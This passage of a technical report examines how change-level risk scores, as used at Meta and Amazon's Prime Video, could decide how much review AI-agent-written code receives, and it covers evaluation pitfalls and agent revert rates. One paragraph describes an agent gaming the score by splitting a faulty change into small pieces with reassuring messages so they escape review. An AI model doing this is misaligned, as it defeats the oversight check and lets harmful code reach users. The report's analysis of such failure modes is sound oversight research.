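# Using change-level risk prediction to decide how much oversight AI-written code changes receive

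## What change-level risk prediction is and what it would decide

Change-level risk prediction means estimating, when someone submits an edit to a codebase, how likely that edit is to cause harm. An edit submitted as a unit is called a change, a commit, a pull request or, at Meta, a diff. A statistical model trained on past changes gives each new one a number, called its risk score. Most of the research goes under the name of just-in-time defect prediction, and for two decades it was meant only to help reviewers and testers choose the changes most worth their time.

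Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes with little or no human editing, have made risk prediction more important. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, mostly because of agents, while the share that people review within a day fell. When people cannot read every change, an organisation can use the risk score to decide which ones they read and which ones land (merge into the shared codebase) without anyone reading them.

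Change-level risk prediction is much older than AI coding agents. In 2000, Audris Mockus and David Weiss of Bell Labs published a model that predicted the risk of changes to the software of 5ESS, a large telephone switch. They assessed each modification request, which could include many separate edits. They found that defects were more likely when the work touched more subsystems and less likely when the programmer had more experience. *Classifying Software Changes* (Kim, Whitehead and Zhang, 2008) instead classified each edit to a single file as clean or buggy, much as a spam filter sorts email. Its classifier learned from the words in the code, the log message, and details such as author and time. Across 12 open source projects, it classified 78% of edits correctly and caught 60% of the buggy ones.

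*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, published in 2013 by Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, gave the field its name. It examined more than 250,000 changes from six open source and five commercial projects, using 14 measures of each change. *KG-Commit*, a 2026 paper in the same field, still calls those measures standard. Mockus was also an author of the 2013 study, and later of Meta's work on the subject.

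### From submission to production

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to stop a photo service from failing when a storage server responds slowly. The agent reads the code, plans an edit, writes a retry loop, runs the tests and submits a change that modifies 60 lines in three files, with a message explaining the fix. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes this as how such agents normally work.

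At a company like Meta, the change would then go through peer review, automated tests and a staged rollout, in which a small part of the system runs the new code first. Engineers watch the logs afterwards and roll the change back if something breaks. A risk score is available before any of these steps, so the organisation can use it to choose an oversight tier (a level of checking) for the retry loop.

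A change with a low enough risk score could land automatically. Meta allows this for some agent-written changes, but only if a language model has also read the code and found nothing risky in it. AI review can therefore be a tier of its own or a condition for skipping the tiers of human review. A risk score could also trigger extra testing. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses change-level prediction to decide how much additional fuzzing, if any, a change gets. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail.

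A higher score could send the retry loop to a person. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a score designed at Amazon's Prime Video to flag changes for ordinary human review, but never to block one by itself. The company had been freezing all deployments, even harmless ones, around live sports broadcasts. Meta also uses its score to recommend reviewers for high-risk changes, which is in effect an expert tier.

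The strictest tier is human sign-off, where a named person approves the change and takes responsibility for it. Meta's code freezes come close to this. During a freeze, a change above the risk threshold cannot land unless its author escalates it to managers, who may accept the reason given (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*). Meta set the threshold to hold back the riskiest 5% of changes on weekends and the riskiest 50% in periods such as Black Friday.

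The consequences of a wrong prediction differ between these uses. Prime Video's flag adds a check, so a wrong flag wastes some of a reviewer's time. Kurup and colleagues accepted more of these false alarms to miss fewer risky changes. Automatic landing removes a check, so a harmful change wrongly scored as low risk enters the codebase without anyone reading it.

### What goes in and what comes out

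The 14 measures of Kamei and colleagues fall into five groups. The right-hand column gives invented but ordinary values for the retry loop.

| Group | What the predictor measures | The retry loop |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems, directories and files touched; entropy, or how evenly the edit spreads over the files | 1 subsystem, 2 directories, 3 files; entropy 0.92 |
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files beforehand | 45 added, 15 deleted; files of about 400 lines |
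| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect | Yes |
| History | Developers who changed these files before; average time since the last change; number of distinct last changes | 2 developers; 4 days; 2 changes |
| Experience | The author's earlier changes: all of them, weighted towards recent years, and in the same subsystem | Depends on whether one counts the agent's account or the engineer who started it |

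Entropy measures how evenly the modified lines are spread across files. If the three files take 30, 20 and 10 of the 60 modified lines, their shares *p* are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3 or 1.58, gives 0.92, which is close to an even spread. In the open source projects, touching more files and fixing a defect both raised the predicted risk, while a longer gap since the previous change lowered it. The retry loop is a fix to files that someone edited four days ago, so its purpose and the short gap would both count towards a higher predicted risk.

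None of these measures depends on what the code does. Meta's logistic regression, a weighted sum of about a dozen predictors, adds some local knowledge, such as whether the file has a past incident or belongs to a critical service. Abreu and colleagues point out that if a file once caused trouble, the model can flag a change that only adds comments to it. They therefore also trained language models on the change's title, its test plan and the code itself. Kurup and colleagues use 28 features drawn from the code change and its message. They leave out author data, partly for privacy and partly so that the score works on a new project with no history. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025), an open source scoring tool, uses a language model that takes the message, the code and the traditional measures together.

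The prediction is usually a probability between 0 and 1. Kamei and colleagues classify a change as defective if its probability is above 0.5. In Kurup and colleagues' data, only one change in 20 was risky, and a threshold of 0.5 missed too many of the risky ones, so they lowered it to 0.2. Language models need an extra step because they produce text. Abreu and colleagues trained theirs to end each past change with a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. The score for a new change is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to those two digits.

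Meta ranks changes by risk score and sets percentile thresholds. P20 lets through only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores, and P5 only the lowest 5%. Ranks help with planning because they fix the workload in advance, but they don't measure absolute risk. If all changes became twice as risky next month, a P20 threshold recalculated from that month's changes would still let through a fifth of them.

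### Five outcomes under one name

A model learns to predict whatever outcome labels the past changes in its training data. Studies of "risk" use at least five outcomes: a defect traced back to the change from a later fix, a revert, an incident, review effort and acceptance.

Most academic work uses traced defects. Tracing is necessary because a bug fix shows where the repair happened and leaves open which earlier change made it necessary, a gap that Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, set out to close. The usual method is SZZ, which takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). Suppose the agent's retry loop landed in March with the line `if attempts > limit: stop`, which permits one attempt too many. In May a user files bug report 12345. In June a developer replaces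 `>` with `>=` and writes "Fix bug 12345". SZZ then works in three steps:

1. It searches the change messages for words such as "fix" or "bug" and for bug numbers, and finds the June change.
2. It looks up number 12345 in the bug database to confirm that June's change really repaired a defect.
3. It compares the file before and after the fix to see which lines the developer altered, and uses the version history to find the last change that had touched those lines. That is the March change, which gets the label "defective".

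If a colleague had renamed `limit` in April, the last step would have traced the defect to that harmless renaming. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (Niu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors of this sort in one dataset and corrected 355 labels. Even without the renaming, the agent's change would have counted as clean until June. The delay between landing a change and learning whether it was defective is called verification latency. If nobody ever fixes a defect, the change that introduced it stays labelled clean.

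A revert, a later change that undoes an earlier one, links a defect more directly to the change that caused it, but developers also revert work because it breaks a formatting rule or because something newer has replaced it. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,257 reverted changes from 22 C and C++ projects and discarded about half, mostly because the stated reasons were too vague to establish a defect. Reverts account for only about 13% of the fix-related changes in those projects, so training a model on them covers a small and probably unusual part of all defects.

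An incident is a fault in production serious enough for the company to record formally. Meta's criteria include the loss of a core function with no workaround, and serious problems with privacy, security or billing. Experts at Meta identify the change that triggered each incident, which makes these labels much cleaner than SZZ's. But incidents are far rarer than defects. About 20% of changes in the open source projects studied by Kamei and colleagues were defective, while 305 of the 181,052 changes in Meta's test data (0.17%) caused an incident. Most defects never become incidents, so a model that is good at finding defects may have learned little about which changes cause incidents.

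Review effort is the work of checking a change, which researchers often approximate by the number of modified lines. It is only partly related to risk. Deleting 2,000 lines of unused code takes a while to read but seldom breaks anything, while a one-character edit to a timeout can bring down a service. Meta's AI reviewer does not automatically approve changes expected to take a lot of effort to review, which is cautious but mixes effort with risk.

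Acceptance is an even less direct measure of harm. Li and colleagues found that maintainers of popular public repositories accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, but a maintainer can reject working code because nobody wanted the feature. A rejected change never runs in production, so nobody learns what it would have done there. A model trained to predict acceptance would reproduce reviewers' good judgement, but it would also miss the problems they tend to miss.

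The differences show up within a single system. Among the changes that Meta's automated review handled, reverts were a third as common as among other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common. Meta had selected those changes for low risk, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of automation. But a team tracking only reverts would have seen a much smaller difference between the two groups than a team tracking incidents.

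Incident labels also cover only the harm that got past the checks in place at the time. If people reviewed all the changes in the training data, a low score means that similar changes rarely caused an incident after review. The model may therefore underestimate the risk of landing such changes without review.

### Measuring a predictor on 20 changes

Suppose 4 of 20 changes are defective. A predictor ranks all 20 from riskiest to safest, and the team flags the top 5. The defective changes rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 9th.

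Precision is the share of flagged changes that are defective, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of defective changes that the team flagged, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. Accuracy, the share of all 20 changes that the predictor classified correctly, is 85%. That figure makes the predictor look better than it is, because a team that flagged nothing would score 80%.

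Precision and recall depend on how many changes are flagged. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the ranking as a whole. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective change ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Pairing each of the 4 defective changes with each of the 16 clean ones gives 4 × 16 = 64 pairs. The predictor ranks six of them wrongly, because the clean change in third place outranks two defective ones and the clean changes in places 5 to 8 each outrank one. The AUC is 58/64, or about 0.91, compared with an expected 0.5 for a random ranking.

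For routing, recall at a budget is more useful. It is the share of harmful changes caught when the team can flag only a fixed share of all changes. Here, recall is 75% with a budget of 25% (five changes) and 50% with a budget of 10% (two changes). Flagging at random would catch 25% and 10% of the harmful changes on average, and Abreu and colleagues judge their models by how far their recall exceeds what random flagging would achieve.

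A budget of 20% of changes can favour quite different models from a budget of 20% of modified lines. Kamei and colleagues used 20% of modified lines, assuming that reading time grows with length. Ranking changes simply by risk then caught only 5% of defective changes in the open source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, worse than chance. Ranking by predicted defects per modified line raised the average to 35%.

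An organisation that wants to land changes automatically has to look at the changes ranked least risky. One of the 15 unflagged changes is defective, about 7%, compared with a base rate (the share of all changes that are harmful) of 20%. If the organisation automatically landed only the ten changes ranked safest, a P50 threshold, no defects would get through, but people would have to read ten changes instead of five.

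Precision, the share of flagged changes that are defective, also depends on the base rate. The toy predictor catches 75% of defective changes and wrongly flags 2 of 16 clean ones, or 12.5%. If those two rates held where 0.17% of changes are harmful, as in Meta's test data, precision would fall from 60% to about 1%, so a reviewer would read about a hundred flagged changes for each one that causes an incident.

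### What routing needs

Risk predictions have to be accurate at the threshold the organisation uses and for the outcome it wants to avoid. A high AUC for predicting traced defects does not measure how many incidents come from the lowest-scoring 20% of changes.

The predictions also have to stay accurate as projects and their authors change. The relation between a change's features and its chance of being defective can shift, which researchers call concept drift. A model trained when people wrote most of the code may misjudge changes written by agents, and verification latency delays the evidence of these errors.

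Another problem is gaming, which means lowering a change's score without lowering its chance of causing harm. An agent whose training or instructions reward landing changes quickly could split the 60-line retry loop into four small changes, each with a reassuring message. A model that relies on size and spread would give each piece a lower risk score, even though the same faulty loop would end up in production.

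Finally, the score has to save the organisation more than it loses through missed defects. In the toy set, the team does 15 fewer reviews but leaves one defective change unreviewed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review, the cost of the defect, and the chance that a reviewer would have caught it.

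## Tests on past changes: how accurate the predictors are

A backtest is the easiest way to check a predictor. Researchers score past changes with known outcomes and compare the scores with what happened. Published results range from barely better than chance to precision above 90%. Some of that spread reflects differences between predictors, but much of it comes from how researchers set up the test.

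### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta built its risk score, the Diff Risk Score, to let safer changes land during code freezes. It now also uses the score in RADAR, its system for landing low-risk changes without human review. When Abreu and colleagues published their comparison of models in 2024, the version in use was a logistic regression. They tested it against several language models, and iDiffLlama-13B did best.

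A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Meta built iDiffLlama by taking Code Llama, a public model trained on code, and training it further on text, code and past internal diffs, so that it learned how a change's title, summary and test plan relate to the lines the author edited. This pre-training needed no information about incidents.

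Fine-tuning taught the model to end each past diff with a 1 for an incident or a 0 for none. To score a new diff, Abreu and colleagues leave off the final digit and read the probabilities the model assigns to 1 and to 0. If 1 gets a probability of 0.03 and 0 gets 0.96, the risk score is about 0.03. They didn't ask the model to write out a risk rating, though that would have been simpler, because they expected such ratings to be inconsistent from one diff to the next, which would make the ranking unreliable.

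The score overstates the probability that an ordinary change will cause an incident, because the model was trained on data with about 70 times the real rate of harmful diffs. Incidents are so rare that the researchers resampled the data to five harmless diffs for every harmful one. The overstatement matters little as long as Meta uses the score to rank changes, as it does when it sets thresholds by percentile.

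The training data covered 855,282 diffs from January 2022 to early May 2023. The test data covered 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, which led to 305 incidents. The test counted how many of those incidents came from the diffs each model ranked riskiest.

| Model | Incidents caught, flagging 5% | Flagging 10% | Flagging 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
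| StarBERT, a smaller language model, fine-tuned | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, not fine-tuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not fine-tuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

For the two rows without fine-tuning, the researchers used the language model only to turn each diff into a list of numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. These classifiers did worse than a regression on about a dozen hand-picked predictors. Pre-training on diffs seems to have mattered more than size, since iDiffLlama beat a model with more than twice as many parameters that was pre-trained on Meta's code but not its diffs.

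At the 10% level, the best model caught about 129 incidents and the regression about 85, but even the best model flagged about 140 changes for every incident it caught. At the 50% level, the gap between them was only 12 incidents, which could easily be luck.

About 35 of the 305 incidents came from the half of changes that iDiffLlama ranked safest. That is one incident per 2,600 changes, about a quarter of the overall rate of one per 600. Abreu and colleagues give no figures for the safest 20% or 5%, two thresholds that RADAR uses.

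The model was also tested outside the organisation that supplied its training data. In another Meta organisation, which shared no code with the first and had 160 incidents, it caught 39.4% of them at the 10% level, while that organisation's own regression caught 26.3%. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply memorised which files cause trouble.

In 2026, Adams and colleagues gave a higher figure of 60% of incident-causing changes caught while flagging 10% of all changes. They present it as an example of what the score is meant to achieve and don't describe a test that produced it. The model had probably changed by then. Meta describes a later version as a fine-tuned Llama model that uses metadata as well as code, which would combine the strengths of the regression and the language model. If the 60% is right and incidents are as common as in 2023, reviewers would read about 100 flagged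 changes for each incident caught, instead of 140.

### Prime Video's much higher scores

Kurup and colleagues report far better results at Amazon's Prime Video. They started from 377 incident reports in which engineers had named a code change as the cause. After discarding uncertain links, they had 149 risky changes and added 2,831 safe ones to match the company's rate of about one risky change in 20. They also tested their method on 22,300 changes, in the same proportion, from ApacheJIT, a public dataset of changes to Apache projects whose defect labels are based on later fixes.

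The paper's predictor uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to measure quantities such as nesting depth and the number of methods in each change, and ordinary style checkers to count violations. XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then makes a prediction from these measurements. On Prime Video's changes, the predictor reached a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.85. On ApacheJIT, precision was 0.69, recall 0.88 and F1 0.77. The paper's headline figures, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81, are averages over the two datasets.

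The researchers ran ablations on the Prime Video data to see which features mattered, retraining the model on one group of features alone or on all the others. The full model's F1 was 0.846.

| Feature group | F1 with only this group | F1 without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the code: length, nesting, classes, methods | 0.809 | 0.781 |
| Size of the change: lines and chunks added, deleted, modified | 0.565 | 0.848 |
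| Type of change and style violations | 0.743 | 0.832 |

Kurup and colleagues conclude that complicated code is a better sign of risk than a large change at Prime Video. But size alone accounted for much of the predictive accuracy when *KG-Commit* tested seven predictors on 11 ApacheJIT projects. A predictor that used only the number of added lines reached an average AUC of 0.750, compared with 0.809 for the best predictor and 0.720 for DeepJIT, a 2019 neural network that reads the commit message and the code.

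The Prime Video team also asked language models directly whether a change was risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, caught 78% of the risky changes, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. It must have flagged about a quarter of all changes. It caught three times as many risky changes as flagging the same number at random would, but still did far worse than XGBoost. Sonnet 3.7 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5, and both are much weaker than current models.

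### Whether code models use the edit

A model that reads code could predict defects by judging what an edit does or by relying on cues that merely correlate with defects, such as certain function names. Nam and colleagues built the ReDef dataset to distinguish between the two. It contains 3,164 changes that developers later reverted because of a defect and 10,268 clean ones, each affecting a single function. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective labels by hand and judged 92 correct, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain a model's failures.

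Four code models were fine-tuned on the older 80% of each project's changes in the ReDef dataset and tested on the newest 10%. CodeBERT, the smallest, did best, with an F1 of 0.40. This is weak, because about 24% of the changes in ReDef are defective, so flagging every change would already give an F1 of 0.38. PR-AUC, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall, is a better measure of skill. CodeBERT's PR-AUC was 0.33, compared with about 0.24 for a random ranking.

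The researchers then tested whether the models' predictions depend on what an edit does. For example, a developer might fix a crash by replacing `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);`. Swapping the added and deleted lines keeps the same words but turns the edit into one that removes a safety check, so a model that uses this information should change its prediction. They trained models on diffs with tags marking each line as added or deleted, then reversed all the tags at test time. CodeBERT's F1 went from 0.395 to 0.392, and its PR-AUC did not change. The F1 of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 0.354 to 0.341. Swapping the old and new versions of the function, or scattering change markers at random, had no larger effect.

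The Qwen2.5 result proves little because the model had no skill to lose. Its F1 was already lower than flagging every change would achieve. The CodeBERT result is more convincing. That model ranked changes better than chance and still did so when the edits were reversed, so its skill must have come from something other than the direction of the edit.

These models are small by today's standards, and the researchers withheld commit messages from them, so their failure doesn't show that a larger model would fail too. Still, good results on past changes don't show that a model's predictions depend on the edit itself, and Abreu and colleagues ran no reversal test on iDiffLlama. Its input includes titles and file names as well as code, and any of these could account for part of its advantage.

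### Random and chronological splits

Prime Video's XGBoost model flagged about 4% of changes and caught 79% of the risky ones. Meta's best model flagged 5% and caught 26%. Meta's precision is much lower because incidents there are rare, but rarity alone does not reduce recall when the same share of changes is flagged. Prime Video's model may use better features, or its incidents may be easier to predict. The two teams also split their data differently.

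Abreu and colleagues trained on older changes and tested on newer ones, with a gap of almost two months in between. Kurup and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the changes at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. A random split lets the model train on changes made after the ones it has to predict. It also separates related changes. If a faulty feature was added in two changes to the same file and both led to an incident, one may end up in the training data and the other in the test, where the model can predict the incident from the file alone.

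The structural features at Prime Video could make this easy. A file with 412 lines, three classes and 17 methods is nearly unique, and decision trees are good at picking out such narrow combinations. Logistic regression is not good at this, and it scored an F1 of 0.145 on the same data. Another possible explanation is that risk depends on complexity in ways a regression cannot capture. A chronological test would help decide between the two explanations, and Kurup and colleagues list one as future work. They also mention results on "held-out 2024 production data", but those figures are identical to the cross-validation ones, so they offer no separate evidence.

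*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured such a leak in a related task, predicting how long a line of code survives before someone removes it. It used concordance, which works like AUC, with 0.5 as chance. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers assigned whole files at random to training or testing. It fell to about 0.75 when they kept all lines from the same commit together, and to 0.72 when they trained on earlier code and tested on later code. A third of the model's apparent advantage over chance therefore came from the random split. The effect could be larger or smaller in defect prediction, but the mechanism is the same, because lines added together tend to have the same outcome.

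Even a chronological split can leak future information into training because of verification latency, the delay before a change's true label is known. A model trained as of the end of April should not use labels that depend on a fix in June. *KG-Commit* deals with this by processing changes one at a time and releasing each label only after a delay. The best F1 under these conditions was 0.704. This is a macro-F1, which averages the scores for defective and clean changes, and clean changes are much easier to classify correctly, so it isn't comparable with the 0.771 that Kurup and colleagues report on ApacheJIT.

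### Class balance

Researchers often test predictors on data with a far higher proportion of harmful changes than a real project has. Earlier studies of vulnerability predictors used only changes that introduced a security vulnerability and changes that fixed one, in roughly equal numbers. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) added all the ordinary changes from the histories of Linux and the video software FFmpeg, for a total of over a million changes. On Linux, the average PR-AUC of eight predictors fell from 0.805 to 0.016.

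Part of the fall in PR-AUC comes from the lower base rate. A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the base rate, which was 0.53 in the balanced data and 0.005 in the full Linux history, where only one change in 218 introduced a known vulnerability. The average predictor therefore still beat chance by a factor of about three on the full history, but in practice almost everything such a predictor flags would be a false alarm.

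Balanced tests can also rank the wrong predictor first. JIT-Fine was the best of the existing predictors on the balanced data, with a PR-AUC of 0.96 on FFmpeg, but on the full Linux history it scored 0.005, no better than chance. It may have learned to distinguish changes that introduce vulnerabilities from changes that fix them, which is little help when most changes do neither. Nguyen and colleagues tried five standard remedies for imbalance, such as duplicating the rare cases or dropping some of the common ones, and none helped.

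### Wrong labels

Most academic backtests get their labels from SZZ, which introduces errors at its first step, a keyword search for bug fixes. When the search misses a fix, the change that caused the bug is usually labelled clean. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (König, Goldenits and colleagues, 2026) tested keyword search on a set of hand-validated fixes and found that it identified fewer than half. Language models small enough to run locally identified most of them.

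Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them adds errors of its own. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested SZZ and its successors on cases where developers or researchers had identified the change that introduced the bug. On the Linux kernel, about half the changes SZZ flagged had not introduced the bug (precision 0.49), and it missed 40% of the changes that had (recall 0.60).

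Such labels limit what a backtest can measure. A perfect predictor, which flags every change that introduced one of these bugs and no others, would seem to have a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 49% when judged against SZZ's labels. Wrong labels can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. A change that touches many lines is more likely to be the last one to have touched lines that a later fix alters, so SZZ will tend to label large changes as bug-introducing. A model that relies on size would then score higher for reproducing SZZ's mistakes.

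One cause of the errors is that SZZ can only trace lines that a fix altered or deleted. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AGENTSZZ* that 17% of fixes in the Linux data only add lines, and that in another 7% the bug came from a different file. SZZ therefore cannot find the cause in nearly a quarter of cases, and filtering its results does not help. Two decades of refinements to SZZ mostly consisted of such filtering, and the table shows that they gained little before language models arrived. RA-SZZ filters out refactorings, LLM4SZZ (2025) has a language model assess the candidates, and Simple-SZZ-Agent is Risse and Böhme's own method.

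| F1 for finding the guilty change | Linux | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ (2005) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| RA-SZZ | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Simple-SZZ-Agent uses a coding agent to find the change that introduced a bug, given the fix, its commit message and the history of every file the fix touched. The agent picks out short strings and searches the history for them. In one case, the fix replaced a call to `fsleep()` that could run when the kernel must not sleep. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the change that had added the call.

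To rule out memorised answers, Risse and Böhme repeated the test on 100 Linux fixes published after the model's training data ended. The F1 was 0.82, and 0.86 with a different agent and model. Tracing a fix cost 4 to 63 cents, depending on the model, which is affordable for a dataset of thousands of fixes.

Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, went further and let Claude Code search the whole repository without restrictions on how it searched. In 32 of their 79 Java cases, the fix's message contained hints about the bug-introducing change beyond its identifier, such as its author or date, and they removed these to make the test harder. Claude Code still reached an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.39 for basic SZZ, whose precision was only 0.28.

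The researchers then examined the 22 cases where Claude Code had disagreed with the developers' answer in at least one of three runs. Claude Code was wrong in six, the developers' answer was wrong in seven, and nine were ambiguous, for instance because one change had introduced a dormant fault and a later one had triggered it. After the researchers corrected or dropped the cases where the developers' answer was wrong or ambiguous, Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.94. That score is probably too high, because they checked the developers' answers only where Claude Code had disagreed. Any case where it agreed with a wrong answer still counts in its favour.

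Agents produce better labels than SZZ. Neither Risse and Böhme nor Kondo and colleagues retrained a predictor on the new labels, so we don't know how much the predictors would improve. Meta and Prime Video mostly avoid the labeling problem because their engineers work out the cause of each incident.

### Changes that people had already reviewed

Even with perfect labels and a strict chronological split, a backtest would not measure everything an organisation needs to know. When Abreu and colleagues say that a model captured an incident, they mean that it flagged the change responsible, not that anyone would then have found the fault. The existing score, from the regression, may also have affected the record. If it was already holding back changes during the test period, and developers fixed some of them as a result, the incidents this prevented would be missing from the data. The backtest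 would then have understated how well the regression works compared with the other models.

Human review, which Meta's changes normally went through, distorts the record in a similar way, and this matters more for automatic landing. Suppose a share *h* of some kind of change is harmful when submitted, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the harmful ones. Incidents then occur at a rate of *h*(1 − *c*), and a model learns to predict that rate. If the organisation stops reviewing these changes, the rate becomes *h*.

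The rate of harmful changes and the rate of incidents after review can rank changes in opposite orders. Suppose 1% of edits to a payment form are harmful, but the mistakes are easy to see and reviewers catch 90% of them. The incident rate is then 0.1%. Suppose also that 0.2% of edits to a cache are harmful, but the faults are subtle and reviewers catch only 25% of them. The incident rate for these edits is 0.15%. A model trained on past incidents would rank the payment edits as safer, and a backtest would score that ranking as correct. Without review, however, the payment edits would cause five times as many incidents per edit as the cache edits.

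Review also changes the code that the model learns from. Abreu and colleagues calculated the regression's features as of when each diff landed, and by then the author had often revised it in response to comments. A score used to decide whether a change needs review has to work on the first version. To estimate *h* itself, an organisation would need either records of the faults that reviewers found and the versions in which they found them, or a random sample of changes that landed without review.

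## Agent-written changes in public repositories: how often they fail and whether failure can be predicted

Almost all the predictors described so far were trained on changes that people wrote. If agents' changes fail more often, or for different reasons, a threshold that was safe for people's changes could let too much harm through.

Most of the evidence on agents' changes comes from public repositories, where anyone can follow what happened to a change after it was merged. Researchers have compared how often agents' and people's changes fail, with conflicting results. They have also tried to predict how much review an agent's pull request will need and whether maintainers will accept it, which is different from predicting whether it will introduce a defect.

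### How researchers identify agent changes

Many of the studies use AIDev, Li and colleagues' dataset of GitHub pull requests. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 116,211 repositories up to August 1, 2025. OpenAI Codex opened 87% of them, and GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code opened the rest. The agents are recognisable by traces such as a branch name that starts with "codex/", a bot account, or a line crediting Claude in the description. For comparison, AIDev also includes 6,618 pull requests by people.

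Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for traces of agents in commits instead. They searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, for bot accounts, telltale phrases in commit messages, tags in author names, and configuration files. No single type of trace was enough. Searching for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits, but adding the signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157.

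Searching by commit and searching by pull request find almost entirely different agents. Claude Code has 850,157 commits in the archive but only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. Codex has 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 identifiable commits, because projects usually squash a Codex pull request into one commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. A study of agent changes based on pull requests is therefore mostly about Codex unless the researchers balance their sample across agents, and a study based on commits barely includes Codex.

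### Reverts and traced defects

Khosravani and Mockus compared three agents with the people working on the same projects. OpenHands and Aider are both open source coding agents.

| Agent | Agent's commits later reverted | People's commits later reverted | Revert ratio | SZZ-style ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 | 0.56 |

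Developers reverted commits by Claude Code and Aider less often than commits by people, but they reverted OpenHands' commits more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands' revert rate was higher because developers use it more in brand-new projects, where they try things out and undo them.

The last column comes from a rougher version of SZZ tracing. For each bug fix by a person, the researchers checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. If an agent makes 30% of a project's commits but only 10% of the commits that come just before a fix, its ratio is 0.33. All three agents have ratios well below 1, which suggests they introduce fewer bugs than their share of commits would predict.

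These ratios are weak evidence, though. They count only fixes by people, so if a developer asks Claude Code to repair something that Claude Code broke, the fault is not counted. People have also had little time to fix an agent's newest commits. Because the archive lacked between 15% and 46% of later commits, the "previous commit" was often the wrong one. Khosravani and Mockus call the ratios the weakest of their evidence on quality.

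In a check of 357 cases, the method agreed with ordinary line-by-line SZZ 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had caused the bug. But ordinary SZZ attributed only 1.1% of those bugs to an agent, so a method that always attributed the bug to a person would have agreed with it just as often.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used ordinary SZZ on pull requests. They collected 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 popular Python projects but compared defects in only 2,275 merged agent requests and 2,275 merged human ones. To select these, they divided the time each project had been using agents into four equal periods and drew the same number of agent and human requests from each.

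In all four periods, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's had introduced bugs. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and it was tiny even then. An earlier evaluation of the SZZ tool used to identify these bug-introducing changes measured a precision of only 0.39. If the tool's errors are equally common for agents and people, they make the two groups look more alike than they are.

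The share of agents' requests blamed for bugs also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that teams had learned to work with agents or that the agents had improved. Another possible explanation is that bugs in later requests had less time to be found before data collection ended in November 2025.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that maintainers reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for people's. The human rate was therefore roughly 12%, about ten times what Khosravani and Mockus found for people's commits. The two studies evidently count different things as reverts. Each study's figures are useful for comparing agents with people, but a team couldn't use them as the revert rate to expect from its own agents.

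### Later fixes, churn and survival

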